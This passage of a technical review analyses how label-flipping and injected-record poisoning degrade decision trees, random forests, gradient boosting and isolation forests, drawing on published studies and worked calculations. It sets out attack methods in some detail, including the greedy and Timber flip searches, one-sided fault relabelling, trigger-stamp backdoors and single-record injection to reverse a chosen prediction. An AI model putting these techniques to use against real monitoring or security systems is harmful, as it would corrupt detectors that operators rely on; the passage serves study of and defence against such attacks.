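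Random flips preserve the order of the gains only on average. In any real table, they also make the gains vary by chance, and a gap of 0.005 is much easier to reverse than one of 0.133. Ghosh and colleagues show that the number of records needed to pick the better split reliably grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p)², where p is the flip rate, so a rate of 40% requires nine times as many records as a rate of 20%. The ratio was similar in their test on an artificial checkerboard pattern, where a single tree needed about 400 training records to reach 95% accuracy at a flip rate of 20% and about 4,000 at 40%.

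Random label flips tend not to change a tree's first few splits, because the groups of samples near the root are large. Groups further down are small, so chance has more effect on how they are split. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) therefore treats changes in a tree's structure and wrong values in its leaves as separate sources of error.

Entropy has no such guarantee. Ghosh and colleagues construct a node in which 30% of the records are positive. One split divides it into equal halves that are 10% and 50% positive. Another sends 30% of the records to a side that is 1% positive and the rest to a side that is 42% positive. On clean labels, entropy favours the second split because it strongly rewards an almost pure group. With 40% of the labels flipped, no group is close to pure, and entropy favours the first split. Gini favours the first split in both cases.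 In their simulations, entropy chose the same split with and without flips, so such reversals are probably rare.

### How many votes a leaf has

A good split is no use if the leaf below it predicts the wrong class. Suppose all the records in a leaf truly belong to one class. The leaf goes wrong when more than half of its labels are flipped, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of that:

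| Records in the leaf | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 0.4% | 11.3% |

The risk rises in proportion to the flip rate in a leaf of one record, but in a leaf of 15 it is negligible at 10%, still tiny at 20%, and almost thirty times higher at 35% than at 20%. Voting protects well against a small share of false labels, but becomes less effective as that share approaches half.

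Mixed leaves are more fragile. If the larger class leads by a margin d (0.2 for a leaf divided 60 to 40), flips reduce the expected margin to (1 − 2p)d. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the majority survives with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of records n satisfies

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (d²(1 − 2p)²)

For 99% certainty at a flip rate of 20%, the bound requires 26 records in a pure leaf and 640 in a leaf split 60 to 40. The bound is loose, as the authors say, and the table above shows that 15 records are enough for the pure leaf.

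Fully grown trees have far smaller leaves than this, partly because of the flips themselves. On clean data, 100 walking windows that lie close together might form a single leaf. If an attacker flips the labels of 20 of them, the group is no longer pure, so the tree keeps splitting until it has separated the false labels from the true ones. Wilton and Ye (2023), in *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels*, prove that with Gini impurity a node stops splitting only if every possible split would leave the class shares unchanged. This almost never happens in a group with random flips.

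They also grew single trees to full depth on five randomly corrupted copies of each training set and tested them on clean labels. One dataset, Covertype, describes patches of forest by map features such as elevation, and has 464,809 training records. With two classes, a Gini tree's accuracy fell from 95.1% on clean data to 84.9%, 75.4%, 66.5% and 58.0% at flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A tree that copied the flips would have scored 86.1%, 77.0%, 68.0% and 59.0%. Even with this many records, the tree gained nothing from voting, because its leaves were too small for correct labels to outvote flipped ones.

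Wilton and Ye also tested trees that choose splits by the share of records they misclassify. These trees stop splitting when no split would change the majority class on either side, so their leaves are larger. On Covertype, accuracy stayed at about 77% as flips rose from 0 to 40%, but on clean data it was 18 points below the Gini tree's. On a mushroom dataset whose classes are easy to tell apart, the larger leaves did almost no harm, and accuracy was 99.9% on clean labels. At 40% flips it was still 98.0%, while the Gini tree's had fallen to 59.1%. Whether larger leaves are worthwhile depends on how much fine detail is needed to tell the classes apart.

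### What a forest adds

Forests usually consist of fully grown trees, so their protection against flipped labels has to come from combining trees. Resampling alone provides little. If every tree gave a new window the label of the most similar training window in its bootstrap sample, the most similar window overall would decide about 63% of the votes, because it is in about 63% of the samples. If its label were false, the forest would copy the error just as a single tree does, no matter how many trees it had.

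Random subsets of features reduce this dependence. Trees that split on different features group the new window with different training windows, so the vote draws on more training windows and a single false label carries less weight.

The trees still share most of their training records, and therefore most of the flips. Ghosh and colleagues use a standard formula for the variance of an average of N trees:

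Variance = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/N

The variance of a forest's averaged output is rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n, where n is the number of trees, σ² is the variance of one tree's output and r is the correlation between trees. Adding trees shrinks only the second term. If r is 0.1, a forest of 100 trees averages out chance errors about as well as nine independent trees would, and a forest of 200 is still equivalent to fewer than ten. Adding trees is therefore a weak remedy for flipped labels.

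The leaf table is also a rough model of a whole forest. If the vote on a typical window effectively depends on 15 independent records, the forest will misclassify 0.4% of such windows at a flip rate of 20% and 11.3% at 35%. It starts to misclassify windows near the border between two classes at lower flip rates, because the neighbouring records had mixed labels even before the attack.

### Measured losses in forests

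Anisetti and colleagues provide the clearest measurements, since they kept their test labels clean. When they flipped randomly chosen training labels, a single random forest had these average accuracies on their four two-class datasets:

| Dataset (training records) | No flips | 10% | 20% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk molecules (1,628) | 91.9% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 80.5% | 69.5% |
| Android malware (11,607) | 98.8% | 96.5% | 92.2% | 87.7% | 76.3% |
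| Spam emails (2,901) | 94.9% | 91.7% | 88.8% | 86.8% | 77.5% |
| Retinal images (864) | 69.9% | 68.1% | 63.9% | 60.6% | 52.3% |

Accuracy falls faster as more labels are flipped, as expected from the voting argument. On the malware data, flipping the first 20% of labels lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and flipping the next 15% lowered it by another 15.9. At a flip rate of 35%, the forest still did better than copying, which would have given 64.6%. The retina forest, which had the fewest records and the most overlap between classes, did barely better than guessing.

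Larger leaves appear to move the bend to a higher flip rate. Ghosh and colleagues trained forests of 100 trees with at least 50 records in every leaf, and one of their datasets was the spam email collection that Anisetti and colleagues also used. On clean labels, the Ghosh forest scored 91.8%, about 3 points less than the Anisetti forest. At a flip rate of 30%, it still scored 91.7%, while the Anisetti forest scored 84.1%. The two teams used different software and different proportions of spam, so leaf size may not explain the whole difference, but the direction is what the binomial table suggests.

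Two datasets in the same study are closer to sensor data: chemical measurements of white wine and simulated telescope recordings of gamma rays. With 30% of labels flipped, the large-leaved forests lost 1.1 points of accuracy on the wine data and 0.6 on the telescope data. With 40% flipped, they lost 5.4 and 3.1. The 5.4-point loss is more serious than it looks, because two thirds of the wines belong to one class. The clean forest was only 10 points more accurate than always predicting that class, and the flips removed about half of this advantage.

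### More classes make random flips weaker

Random flips do less harm when there are many classes, because the false labels split their votes. In a pure group with K classes, the true class keeps a share 1 − p of the labels, and each wrong class gets only p/(K − 1). The true class leads each rival by

1 − pK/(K − 1)

At a flip rate of 20%, this lead is 60 percentage points with two classes, 76 with six and 78 with ten. The expected Gini gain of every split is multiplied by the square of this lead, expressed as a fraction, so flips also weaken the splits less when there are more classes.

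This probably explains much of the mild result in Khan and Abusager (2026), *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They trained three kinds of classifier on two sets of 8,000 small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, each with ten classes. They flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the training labels and tested on 2,000 images with clean labels. The forest never lost more than 0.75 points. With 20% of the labels flipped, logistic regression lost 7.1 points on the digits and 5.0 on the clothing, and a linear support vector machine lost 5.0 and 6.0.

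The forest has a clear advantage over the linear models, but its exact losses are uncertain. Khan and Abusager used a single random seed, and the standard error of each accuracy is between 0.5 and 1 percentage point. On the clothing images, the forest scored higher with 20% of the labels flipped than with 5%, which can only be chance. A monitor that separates "normal" from "faulty" has two classes, so its operator should expect losses closer to those reported by Anisetti and colleagues.

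### Flips in one direction

So far, every record has had the same chance of a false label. If an attacker instead relabels a share e of the fault records as "normal" and leaves the normal records alone, a group with a true fault share of q has a labelled fault share of (1 − e)q. The difference in fault share between the two sides of any split shrinks by the same factor, 1 − e, so with two classes, Gini gain again ranks the splits in the same order.

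If an attacker relabels a fraction e of the faults as normal, a leaf that contains only faults loses its fault majority once e exceeds 50%, and a mixed leaf loses it sooner. At e = 40%, a leaf needs to be at least 83% faults to keep predicting "fault". If faults make up 2% of the table, relabeling 60% of them changes only 1.2% of all labels, which is a tiny poisoning rate by the usual measure.

Majority voting within a leaf then helps the attacker. With 60% of the faults relabelled, a leaf containing only true faults is wrong 60% of the time if it holds one record, 68% if it holds five and 79% if it holds 15. Large leaves, which protect against evenly spread flips, therefore make this attack more reliable.

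Wilton and Ye have evidence for this reversal, although they do not present it that way. They compared flipping 30% of both classes with flipping 20% of one class and 40% of the other. The fully grown Gini trees scored 66.5% on Covertype in both cases, as expected of trees that copy single records. The trees with larger leaves scored 76.9% with equal flip rates and 69.2% with unequal ones. They also did worse with unequal rates on four of the other five datasets.

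*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tried such an attack on acoustic sensor data by relabelling 48 trucks as cars, which changed 0.5% of the training labels. The model then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

Trucks made up about 3% of the training examples, so the 48 flipped labels were about a sixth of the truck labels. A forest with pure truck leaves should still classify trucks correctly. But if trucks and cars sound alike, many leaves will be mixed, and in a leaf where 55% of the records are trucks, relabeling a sixth of those trucks as cars gives cars the majority. Whether a forest would fail as completely as the model in the experiment depends on how many of its leaves are this evenly divided.

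Label flips do even more damage as part of a backdoor attack. Khan and Abusager also stamped a small white square on some training images and labelled all of these as class 0. With 5% of the images altered, the forest assigned class 0 to every stamped test image of a digit, while its accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at 94.8%. Randomly flipping labels at the same rate lowered its accuracy by half a point. Trees can put the stamped images in separate leaves where every training label is class 0, so there are no true labels to outnumber the false ones.

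### Why boosting chases false labels

Boosting fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. A correct prediction for a mislabelled record counts as an error, so boosting pushes later trees towards the wrong label.

AdaBoost, an early boosting method, does this in an extreme form. After each round, it increases the weight of the records that the latest tree misclassified. If that tree had a weighted error of 30%, their weight grows by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, relative to the others. If five such trees in a row predict a flipped record's true class, that record ends up with about 69 times the weight of one whose label they all predicted. In *Random Forests*, the 2001 paper that introduced random forests, Leo Breiman altered about 5% of the training labels in nine datasets and found that AdaBoost's error generally rose much more than the forests' error.

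Modern gradient boosting is less extreme. With the logarithmic loss, a record's residual can never exceed 1 in size, which limits the weight any single record can gain. But the flipped records still come to dominate as the model becomes more certain of the true classes. When it is 90% certain, a false label leaves a residual nine times as large as a correct one, so if ten of 100 such records have false labels, those ten account for half the total size of the residuals that the next tree has to fit.

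Some settings slow this process down. By default, XGBoost rejects any leaf in which the sum of P(1 − P) over the records is below 1, where P is the current predicted probability in a two-class problem. A leaf therefore needs at least four records when P is 0.5 for each of them, and at least 12 when P is 0.9 or 0.1. This prevents a single flipped record from getting its own leaf, although it can in a fully grown forest tree.

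*Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) tracks a model's predictions for mislabelled records over 100 rounds of boosting. At first, the model mostly predicted their true classes. With symmetric flips, it became as likely to predict the false label as the true one after about 95 rounds. When each class's flips all went to one other class, at a rate of 10%, this took only about 60 rounds. Accuracy on the clean test set also fell more quickly with these one-way flips.

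Adding trees to a forest at worst wastes time, but adding rounds of boosting can increase the harm from false labels. Stopping boosting early helps, but an operator usually chooses the stopping point with validation data from the same poisoned source. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* proves that this choice is reliable in general only if the flips are evenly spread.

### The phone data

Of the studies discussed here, only Shahid and colleagues directly compare forests and boosting on physical sensor data. They trained four models with default settings on the dataset of phone movements, which covers six activities. The table below gives the models' accuracies in percent. The last row, which is calculated rather than taken from their paper, gives the accuracy of a forest that reproduces every flip in its training data.

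| Model | No flips | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 92 | 92 | 84 | 80 | 56 | 45 | 27 |
| XGBoost | 96 | 93 | 83 | 80 | 55 | 45 | 27 |
| Single tree | 86 | 83 | 65 | 63 | 35 | 27 | 18 |
| Neural network | 94 | 93 | 77 | 71 | 39 | 27 | 19 |
| Forest that copies every flip | 92 | 91 | 87 | 83 | 78 | 74 | 65 |

If the reported results are accurate, these are by far the worst losses in any study of random label flips on trees. The authors call all four models useless at a flip rate of 15%.

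The flips they describe should not be able to reduce the forest's accuracy to 27%. They replaced each chosen label with a random one of the other five. At a flip rate of 30%, a group of samples from one class would still have 70% correct labels and about 6% for each wrong class, so a majority vote would almost never fail. Even a forest that copied every flip would be 65% accurate. Flipping 30% of the test labels as well would not explain the result, because that forest would still agree with about 48% of the test labels.

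Something else must have contributed. The flips may have been less random than described, for instance if they fell mainly on certain activities or always changed a given activity to the same wrong one. The percentage may also refer to something other than the share of training labels. Shahid and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, so their figures are poor evidence of how many random flips an activity recogniser can withstand.

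The ranking of the models is more useful, because all four faced the same kind of attack. The forest and XGBoost scored within a point of each other at every rate, and both did much better than the single tree and the neural network. XGBoost started 4 points higher than the forest, so it lost more, but nothing here suggests that boosting fails at flip rates that a forest tolerates. XGBoost's default settings may have helped it, since a short run with shallow trees has less chance to learn false labels.

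Newer work on other physical sensors has not filled the gap. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (2026) studies the use of radar to recognise people's movements. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels reduced the accuracy of two models to around 70%. These models learn their own features from the radar signal, so the result is weak evidence about trees trained on a table of summaries. It does suggest that using physical measurements does not by itself protect a model from label flips.

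### Traffic from connected devices

Wulnye and colleagues found tree ensembles more robust than logistic regression and neural networks on device traffic. They tested four attacks on three datasets, each with more than a million records. One attack flipped labels, one injected records with extreme or noisy values, one altered malicious records to resemble harmless ones, and one added artificial outliers.

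Only label flips caused notable losses for the forest and gradient boosting. Both kept most of their accuracy when the researchers injected extreme values, while logistic regression and the neural network deteriorated on one dataset. The disguised records had the same pattern of effects, with little effect on the other two datasets. The artificial outliers barely affected the forest, gradient boosting or the neural network.

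That order makes sense for trees. A threshold test treats values of 1,000 and 1,000,000 alike if both lie above the threshold, so the more extreme value has no extra influence, unlike in a linear model. A false label counts in full in whichever leaf the record reaches. The poisoning rates are unknown, though, so the label flips may also have done more damage because there were more of them.

Growing trees on separate datasets can limit the damage from flipped labels. *BRFID* (2026) describes a forest for detecting cyberattacks in which three parties each grow trees on their own traffic and share only the trees. When one party flipped up to 60% of its labels, its own model lost 15.6 points of accuracy, but the joint forest stayed accurate because two thirds of its trees came from honest parties. The 15.6-point loss is oddly small for a 60% flip rate. With two classes and evenly spread flips,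 false labels would outnumber true ones, and the model would be wrong more often than right. The rate may apply to only part of the labels, or there may be more than two classes.

Pooling trees protects against flipped labels only if most of the trees were trained on correct labels. If two of the three parties flipped their labels in the same way, their trees would outvote the third party's.

### Isolation forests and false "normal" records

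Many monitoring systems have too few labelled faults to train a classifier, but an isolation forest needs no labels. It grows each tree by repeatedly splitting the records on a random feature, at a random threshold within that feature's range, until each record is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual records end up alone after only a few splits, so a short average path marks a record as an anomaly.

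Suppose normal temperatures lie between 20 and 25 degrees, and the sample contains one reading of 45. A random threshold between 20 and 45 has an 80% chance of falling in the empty gap between 25 and 45, so one cut usually isolates the 45-degree reading.

Flipped labels can do harm even though the algorithm never looks at labels, because people usually train it on the records labelled "normal". An attacker who labels faults or cyberattacks as normal therefore gets them into the training set. If there are ten more readings close to 45 degrees, the first cut will separate the whole cluster from the rest, and isolating any one reading in it will take about four more cuts. The readings then have longer paths and look less anomalous. An honest operator can cause the same problem by assuming that a machine's first months were free of faults when a bearing was already wearing out.

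Zahoor, Abbasi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust IoT security using isolation forest and one class SVM algorithms*, tried such an attack on the ToN-IoT traffic data by relabelling 30% of the attack records as normal and retraining an isolation forest of 100 trees. Based on the record counts they report, attacks would then have made up about 14% of the supposedly normal training data. They conclude that the mislabelled records significantly reduced performance.

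Their isolation forest was a poor test case, however, because it hardly worked before the poisoning. On clean data, it found only 8% of the attacks and had an accuracy of 63.0%. A program that labelled everything "normal" would have been right about 64% of the time. Zahoor and colleagues suggest that random partitioning works poorly when attack traffic closely resembles normal traffic. Because the forest detected so few attacks to begin with, the experiment cannot show how much the same mislabelling would harm an isolation forest that works well.

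## Label flips chosen for maximum damage

At low rates, random flips do little harm to a forest because the true labels outvote most of them. An attacker who can see the training data can avoid flips that would be outvoted. When Anisetti and colleagues randomly flipped 10% of the labels in a collection of spam emails, their forest lost about 3 points of accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues flipped the same share in a version of the same collection but chose which labels to flip, and their forest lost 13 points. The two forests differed in size and settings, so the comparison is rough.

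### Why the worst flips are hard to find

Many poisoning attacks on neural networks use a gradient, which measures how much the model's error changes when a training value changes slightly. The attacker changes the data in the direction that raises the error, then repeats the calculation.

A tree has no useful gradient. In the table of eight windows, the test "spread ≤ 0.10" had a Gini gain of 0.30, against 0.167 for the next-best tests. A small change to the data leaves that test with the highest gain, so the tree stays the same. A slightly larger change can give another test the highest gain, and then everything below that split may change.

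Trying every set of flips is impossible. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 records from 1,000, and a computer that trained a million trees a second would need about eight billion years to test them all.

The practical alternative is a greedy search, which settles on one flip at a time. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, used one against linear classifiers. Applied to a tree, it works like this:

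1. Flip one label, train a new tree and note its accuracy.
2. Restore the label and do the same for every other record.
3. Keep the flip that lowered accuracy the most.
4. Start again with that flip in place, until the attacker has used up all k flips.

Choosing k flips among n records this way takes about n × k trees. Ten flips among 1,000 records take 10,000 trees, which is easy. Five hundred flips among 5,000 records take up to 2.5 million. The attacker can save time by accepting the first flip that lowers accuracy (early stopping). If each round tests only a tenth of the records on average, the total falls to about 250,000 trees.

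A greedy search can miss label flips that work only in combination. Suppose a leaf holds three correctly labelled records and the tree's settings prevent further splits. Flipping one label leaves a majority of two to one, so the prediction stays the same. Flipping a second would reverse the prediction, but the search may never make the first flip because it has no benefit on its own.

### How Timber speeds up the search

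Timber, the attack that Calzavara and colleagues designed for decision trees, flips the same labels as the greedy search but avoids most of the retraining, because one flip rarely changes the splits near the root.

The attack first works out how a flip would affect each split. With two classes, positive and negative, there are only four possibilities, because the gain depends on how many records of each class lie on each side and not on which records they are. In the authors' worked example, the group has an entropy of 0.99 and the best split has a gain of 0.16. Their figures fit a split with four positive records and one negative on the left, and two positive and four negative on the right:

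| Flipped record | Left side afterwards | Right side afterwards | New gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 positive, 1 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative | 0.16 |
| Positive, on the left | 3 positive, 2 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative | 0.05 |
| Negative, on the left | 5 positive, 0 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative | 0.44 |
| Positive, on the right | 4 positive, 1 negative | 1 positive, 5 negative | 0.31 |
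| Negative, on the right | 4 positive, 1 negative | 3 positive, 3 negative | 0.07 |

Flipping the label of a record in the majority class on its side of a split makes the split worse, while flipping a minority record's label makes it better, because the false label matches most of the others on that side.

Timber then does the same calculation for every rival split. Suppose a rival has three positive and four negative records on its left, and three positive and one negative on its right. Its gain is 0.07, but it rises to 0.15 if the attacker flips a positive record on its left. If that record is also on the left of the current best split, the best split's gain falls to 0.05 and the rival replaces it. If the record is on the right of the best split, the best split's gain rises to 0.31 and it remains the best.

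A record is stable at a node if flipping its label would leave the node's split unchanged. Timber marks the stable records at every node while it grows the tree. This adds little work, since the training algorithm already counts the classes on both sides of every candidate split.

To test a flip, Timber follows the record down from the root to the first node where it is not stable, and retrains the tree only from that node down. In the paper's example, a flip in a table of 1,000 records doesn't change the split at the root but does change the split at a node with 400 records. Timber regrows that part of the tree from the 400 records and keeps the rest. If the record is stable all the way down, the flip can only change the vote in its leaf.

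The early-stopping version also tests records in a different order. It scores each record by the share of the training set that reaches the first node where the record is not stable, and starts with the lowest scores. These flips take the least computation to test. Timber with early stopping did slightly more damage than an ordinary greedy search with early stopping on three of four datasets, and was one point behind on the fourth. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that changes confined to a small part of the tree add up to steadier losses.

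### From one tree to a forest, but not to boosting

The trees of a random forest grow independently, so Timber can mark stable records in each tree separately. To decide when to test a record, it averages the record's scores over the trees, or takes the highest score if the trees are retrained in parallel, because the slowest tree then determines the retraining time. It measures damage on the whole forest because the other trees can outvote one damaged by a flip.

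This shortcut doesn't work for gradient boosting. Each tree depends on the ones before it, so retraining one branch of one tree is not enough. The table of four cases doesn't apply either, because boosted trees choose their splits by the size of the residuals, which differ from record to record.

Boosting is still vulnerable to the plain greedy search. The only obstacle for an attacker is the computation needed to retrain the whole boosted model for every flip. Calzavara and colleagues leave a faster attack on boosting for future work.

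### Damage to small forests

Calzavara and colleagues tested Timber on four two-class tables, using 80% of the records for training and the rest for testing. The attacker could flip up to 10% of the training labels, all of them in the positive class. These are the results at 10%, before any defence:

| Dataset | Records | Trees in the forest | Clean F1 | F1 after Timber | F1 after Timber with early stopping | Accuracy, clean and after Timber |
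|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 (molecules) | 6,598 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 96%, 88% |
| Wine | 6,497 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 99%, 86% |
| Spambase (emails) | 4,601 | 15 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 94%, 81% |
| Breast Cancer | 569 | 14 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 96%, 71% |

The full search did more harm than early stopping on every dataset except Musk2. That exception is possible because choosing the most harmful flip in each round does not always produce the most harmful set of flips.

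The F1 scores fell most on Musk2, partly because the attacker could flip so many labels in a small class. The positive class makes up only 15% of the table, so flipping 10% of all labels, all from that class, mislabels about two thirds of its training records. Even carelessly chosen flips would do great harm at that rate.

The published scores allow a fairer comparison, although the paper does not make it. If A is the accuracy and F the F1 score, the correctly identified positive records make up this share of the test set:

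F(1 − A) / (2(1 − F))

Dividing each score by the positive class's share of the records gives the recall for that class. The clean scores imply that the positive class is smaller than the negative class in the first three datasets and larger in Breast Cancer.

| Dataset | Share of the positive class flipped | Recall of an otherwise perfect forest that copies the flips | Approximate recall after Timber |
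|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 67% | 33% | 26% |
| Wine | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Spambase | 26% | 74% | 57% |
| Breast Cancer | 16% | 84% | 59% |

On Musk2, Timber did only slightly more damage than the forest would have suffered by simply copying the flipped labels. On Breast Cancer, Timber flipped the labels of about one in six positive records, and the forest missed about two in five positives. If the flips had been random, a forest whose voting worked well would have missed fewer than one in six. Timber's advantage on Spambase is smaller than it looks, because the forest trained on clean data already missed about a tenth of the spam.

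Calzavara and colleagues also tried random flips, but left out the results because the flips performed so poorly. That would be surprising on Musk2 if the random flips were also confined to the positive class. Without the figures, readers cannot tell exactly how much damage came from choosing the records and how much from choosing the class.

### How long the attack takes

The team ran the attacks on a server with 16 parallel threads and stopped any that took longer than ten hours. The times for flipping 10% of the labels were:

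| Dataset | Greedy search | Timber | Greedy search with early stopping | Timber with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 3 h 8 min | 29 min |
| Wine | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Spambase | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 1 h 12 min | 15 min |
| Breast Cancer | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 55 s | 37 s |

Timber saves the most time when flips affect only small branches. With early stopping, more than 60% of the records in Musk2 and Spambase had an average score below 0.5, so testing them involved less than half the training set. In Wine, fewer than 30% of records did. On the tiny Breast Cancer table, the full version of Timber took more time to mark the stable records than it saved by marking them.

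An attack that takes half an hour on one server is practical, but larger sensor tables would take longer. On the phone dataset, a plain greedy search for 735 flips among 7,352 windows would train about 5.4 million forests even if the attacker tried only one false label per window, and with six activities there are five to try. Timber would also need a table of 60 cases instead of four, because a flip could involve any of 30 ordered pairs of classes on either side of a split.

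### Which records measure the damage

The attacker needs records on which to measure accuracy at every step. The search by Paudice and colleagues uses a separate validation set. Calzavara and colleagues don't state which records Timber uses to choose its flips. They describe only a training set and a test set for the attack.

If Timber chose its flips by their effect on the test set, the reported damage is probably too high. The Breast Cancer test set has about 114 records, and the attacker can make about 45 flips. A search that tries hundreds of candidates per round can find flips that happen to cause errors on particular test records but may do less harm on new records. Early stopping would make this worse, because it accepts a flip that causes just one more error.

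A fair experiment needs three datasets: one to poison, one the attacker uses to choose which labels to flip, and one to test on that neither the attacker nor the training algorithm has used. A real attacker would rarely have the operator's test records, so they would also have to choose flips using separate data, which they could set aside from their own records.

### How far the results reach

Timber assumes that the attacker has complete knowledge. This fits someone who has broken into the training database better than a dishonest contributor to a crowdsensing project, who can relabel only their own windows. The researchers also tuned each forest on clean data and kept its settings fixed after the poisoning.

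The researchers also considered only small forests of 2 to 15 trees and did not use bootstrap samples, so every flip reached every tree. In an ordinary forest, about 37% of the trees would be trained without a given flipped record.

More trees would make a greedy search harder. In a forest of seven, a flip that changes one tree's vote can overturn a four-to-three majority. In a forest of 100, one tree rarely decides the outcome, so many flips would appear harmless when tested alone. If no flip lowers accuracy, Timber makes the one that raises it least, so that later flips might lower it. But the search then has little to guide it. It is unknown whether larger forests would lose less accuracy in the end, because their trees would still share most of the false labels.

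None of the four tables contains readings from a deployed sensor. Wine comes closest, since its 11 features are laboratory measurements, but each wine is a separate record. In a table of overlapping sensor windows, a flipped window usually sits between near-copies with the correct label. The attacker might have to flip a run of windows to change a prediction, which would use up the budget faster.

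### Cheaper rules for choosing records

An attacker who cannot retrain the model thousands of times can rank the records once and flip the labels of those at the top. Calzavara and colleagues compared Timber with two such rules, taken from earlier work on spam filters. One scores each record by an entropy measure, and the other divides the records into two clusters and selects by distance. Neither rule uses the model under attack, and both finish within seconds.

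On Musk2, the entropy rule was the more effective of the two rules. It lowered the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.49, about four fifths of the drop that the full version of Timber achieved. On all four datasets, both rules did less damage than the searches that retrain the model. Since the attacker in this experiment could mislabel two thirds of the positive class, much of the entropy rule's success on Musk2 probably also came from the number of flips.

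#### Records near the decision boundary

Another rule is to flip the labels of the records closest to the boundary between the classes. Butt, Hussien and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks*, using an old benchmark for detecting cyberattacks that consists of connection records from a simulated military network. They flipped the labels of records within a distance threshold of 0.5 from the boundary.

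| Model | Clean accuracy | After flips near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.8% | 54.9% |
| Support vector classifier | 84.7% | 56.9% |
| Random forest | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| XGBoost | 82.9% | 84.0% |

The label flips ruined the first two models but did not harm the tree ensembles. The support vector classifier classified every test record as an attack, so its accuracy of 56.9% is the share of attacks in the test set.

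A one-dimensional example suggests why label flips harm trees less. Suppose windows with a spread below 1 are "standing" and those above 1 are "walking", and an attacker flips every label between 0.8 and 1.2. A tree can add thresholds at 0.8 and 1.2 and still classify everything outside that band correctly. Logistic regression has only one threshold on a single feature, so the false labels affect its predictions over the whole range.

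This is one reason not to apply results for linear models to forests, but the experiment is only weak evidence that boundary flips are harmless. Butt and colleagues do not state how many labels they flipped or which model's boundary they used. They describe an 80–20 split, but the sizes they give for the training and test sets, 125,973 and 25,194 records, do not match it. The small rises in accuracy for the forest and XGBoost are best treated as no clear change.

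#### Outliers

The attack in *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (Paracha, 2025) does the opposite, aiming to flip the records farthest from the boundary. The attacker knows the dataset and the type of model but has no access to the model itself, so they train a substitute and use it to rank the records. This attacker is more realistic than Timber's.

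For a forest, Paracha measures a record's "distance" by its average depth in the substitute's trees, but depth is a poor measure of distance from the boundary. In the tree grown from the eight windows, the three clearest standing windows reach a leaf after one split, while the fidgeter and the walkers need two. Deep records are often hard to tell apart, so the attack on forests may select records near a boundary more often than its name suggests.

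Flipping 25% of the labels cut a forest's accuracy on a table of 603 skin lesions from 87% to 61.25%. A single tree lost only 17.9 points on the same data, compared with almost 26 for the forest, although Paracha describes forests as relatively robust to the attack. On images of handwritten digits, a forest still scored 82.38% with 25% of the labels flipped.

False test labels may explain part of these losses. In Paracha's written procedure, the attacker flips labels before the data is split into training and test sets, although a diagram of the attack shows a clean test set. If a quarter of the test labels in a four-class dataset were false, an unharmed forest with a true accuracy of 87% would score about 66%, not far above the reported 61.25%. The digit result is evidence against this explanation, because the forest scored above 75%, the most that even a perfect classifier would score on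 such labels unless it could predict which ones were false.

A second experiment used a forest with adversarial training, a defence that adds slightly altered copies of records to the training data. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced its accuracy on the skin data from 80% to 58.2%. However, Paracha's count of errors by class adds up to 78 mistakes among 151 test records, which is an accuracy of about 48%, not 58.2%.

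The label flips made the forest find more cancers but give far more false alarms. In the same count, the poisoned forest missed 13 of the 24 malignant lesions, compared with 20 for the clean forest, and misclassified 63 of the 115 benign lesions, compared with 5. The clean forest was a weak starting point, since calling every lesion benign would have been right 76% of the time.

Paracha also attacked models that manage radio traffic in a waste-recycling plant, where robot arms and display screens share a wireless band. The records come from a simulation and describe the number of devices, data rates and delays. At a flip rate of 20%, the support vector machine lost the most accuracy (6.6 points), the neural network lost the least (2.9), and the forest fell in between. All three losses were much smaller than those on the skin data. The chapter doesn't compare its attack with random flips on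 any dataset, so its results don't show whether choosing outliers makes an attack stronger.

Experiments on real sensor readings have not tested these rules on trees. *LFD-IDS* (Pooranian, Taheri and Martinelli, 2025) used tyre temperatures, tyre pressures and GPS positions from connected vehicles, but it flipped labels at random and tested only a neural network.

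## Injected records

An attacker who injects a record chooses its values as well as its label, whereas a label flip can only change a record already in the table. The attacker can therefore place the injected record exactly where it will do harm, so a targeted attack needs very few records. In a random forest with default settings, one injected record is usually enough to reverse one chosen prediction.

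### One copy of one record

Suppose an attacker knows the exact feature values of a window that the forest will classify later. The window comes from a faulty pump, but the attacker wants the forest to classify it as "normal". They add one copy of the window to the training table with the label "normal".

Every fully grown tree whose bootstrap sample contains the injected copy, labelled "normal", will misclassify the faulty window. The copy and the window have identical values, so each threshold test sends both the same way and they end in the same leaf. Leaves in a fully grown tree are pure, so this one contains only "normal" labels, however many correctly labelled faulty windows lie nearby.

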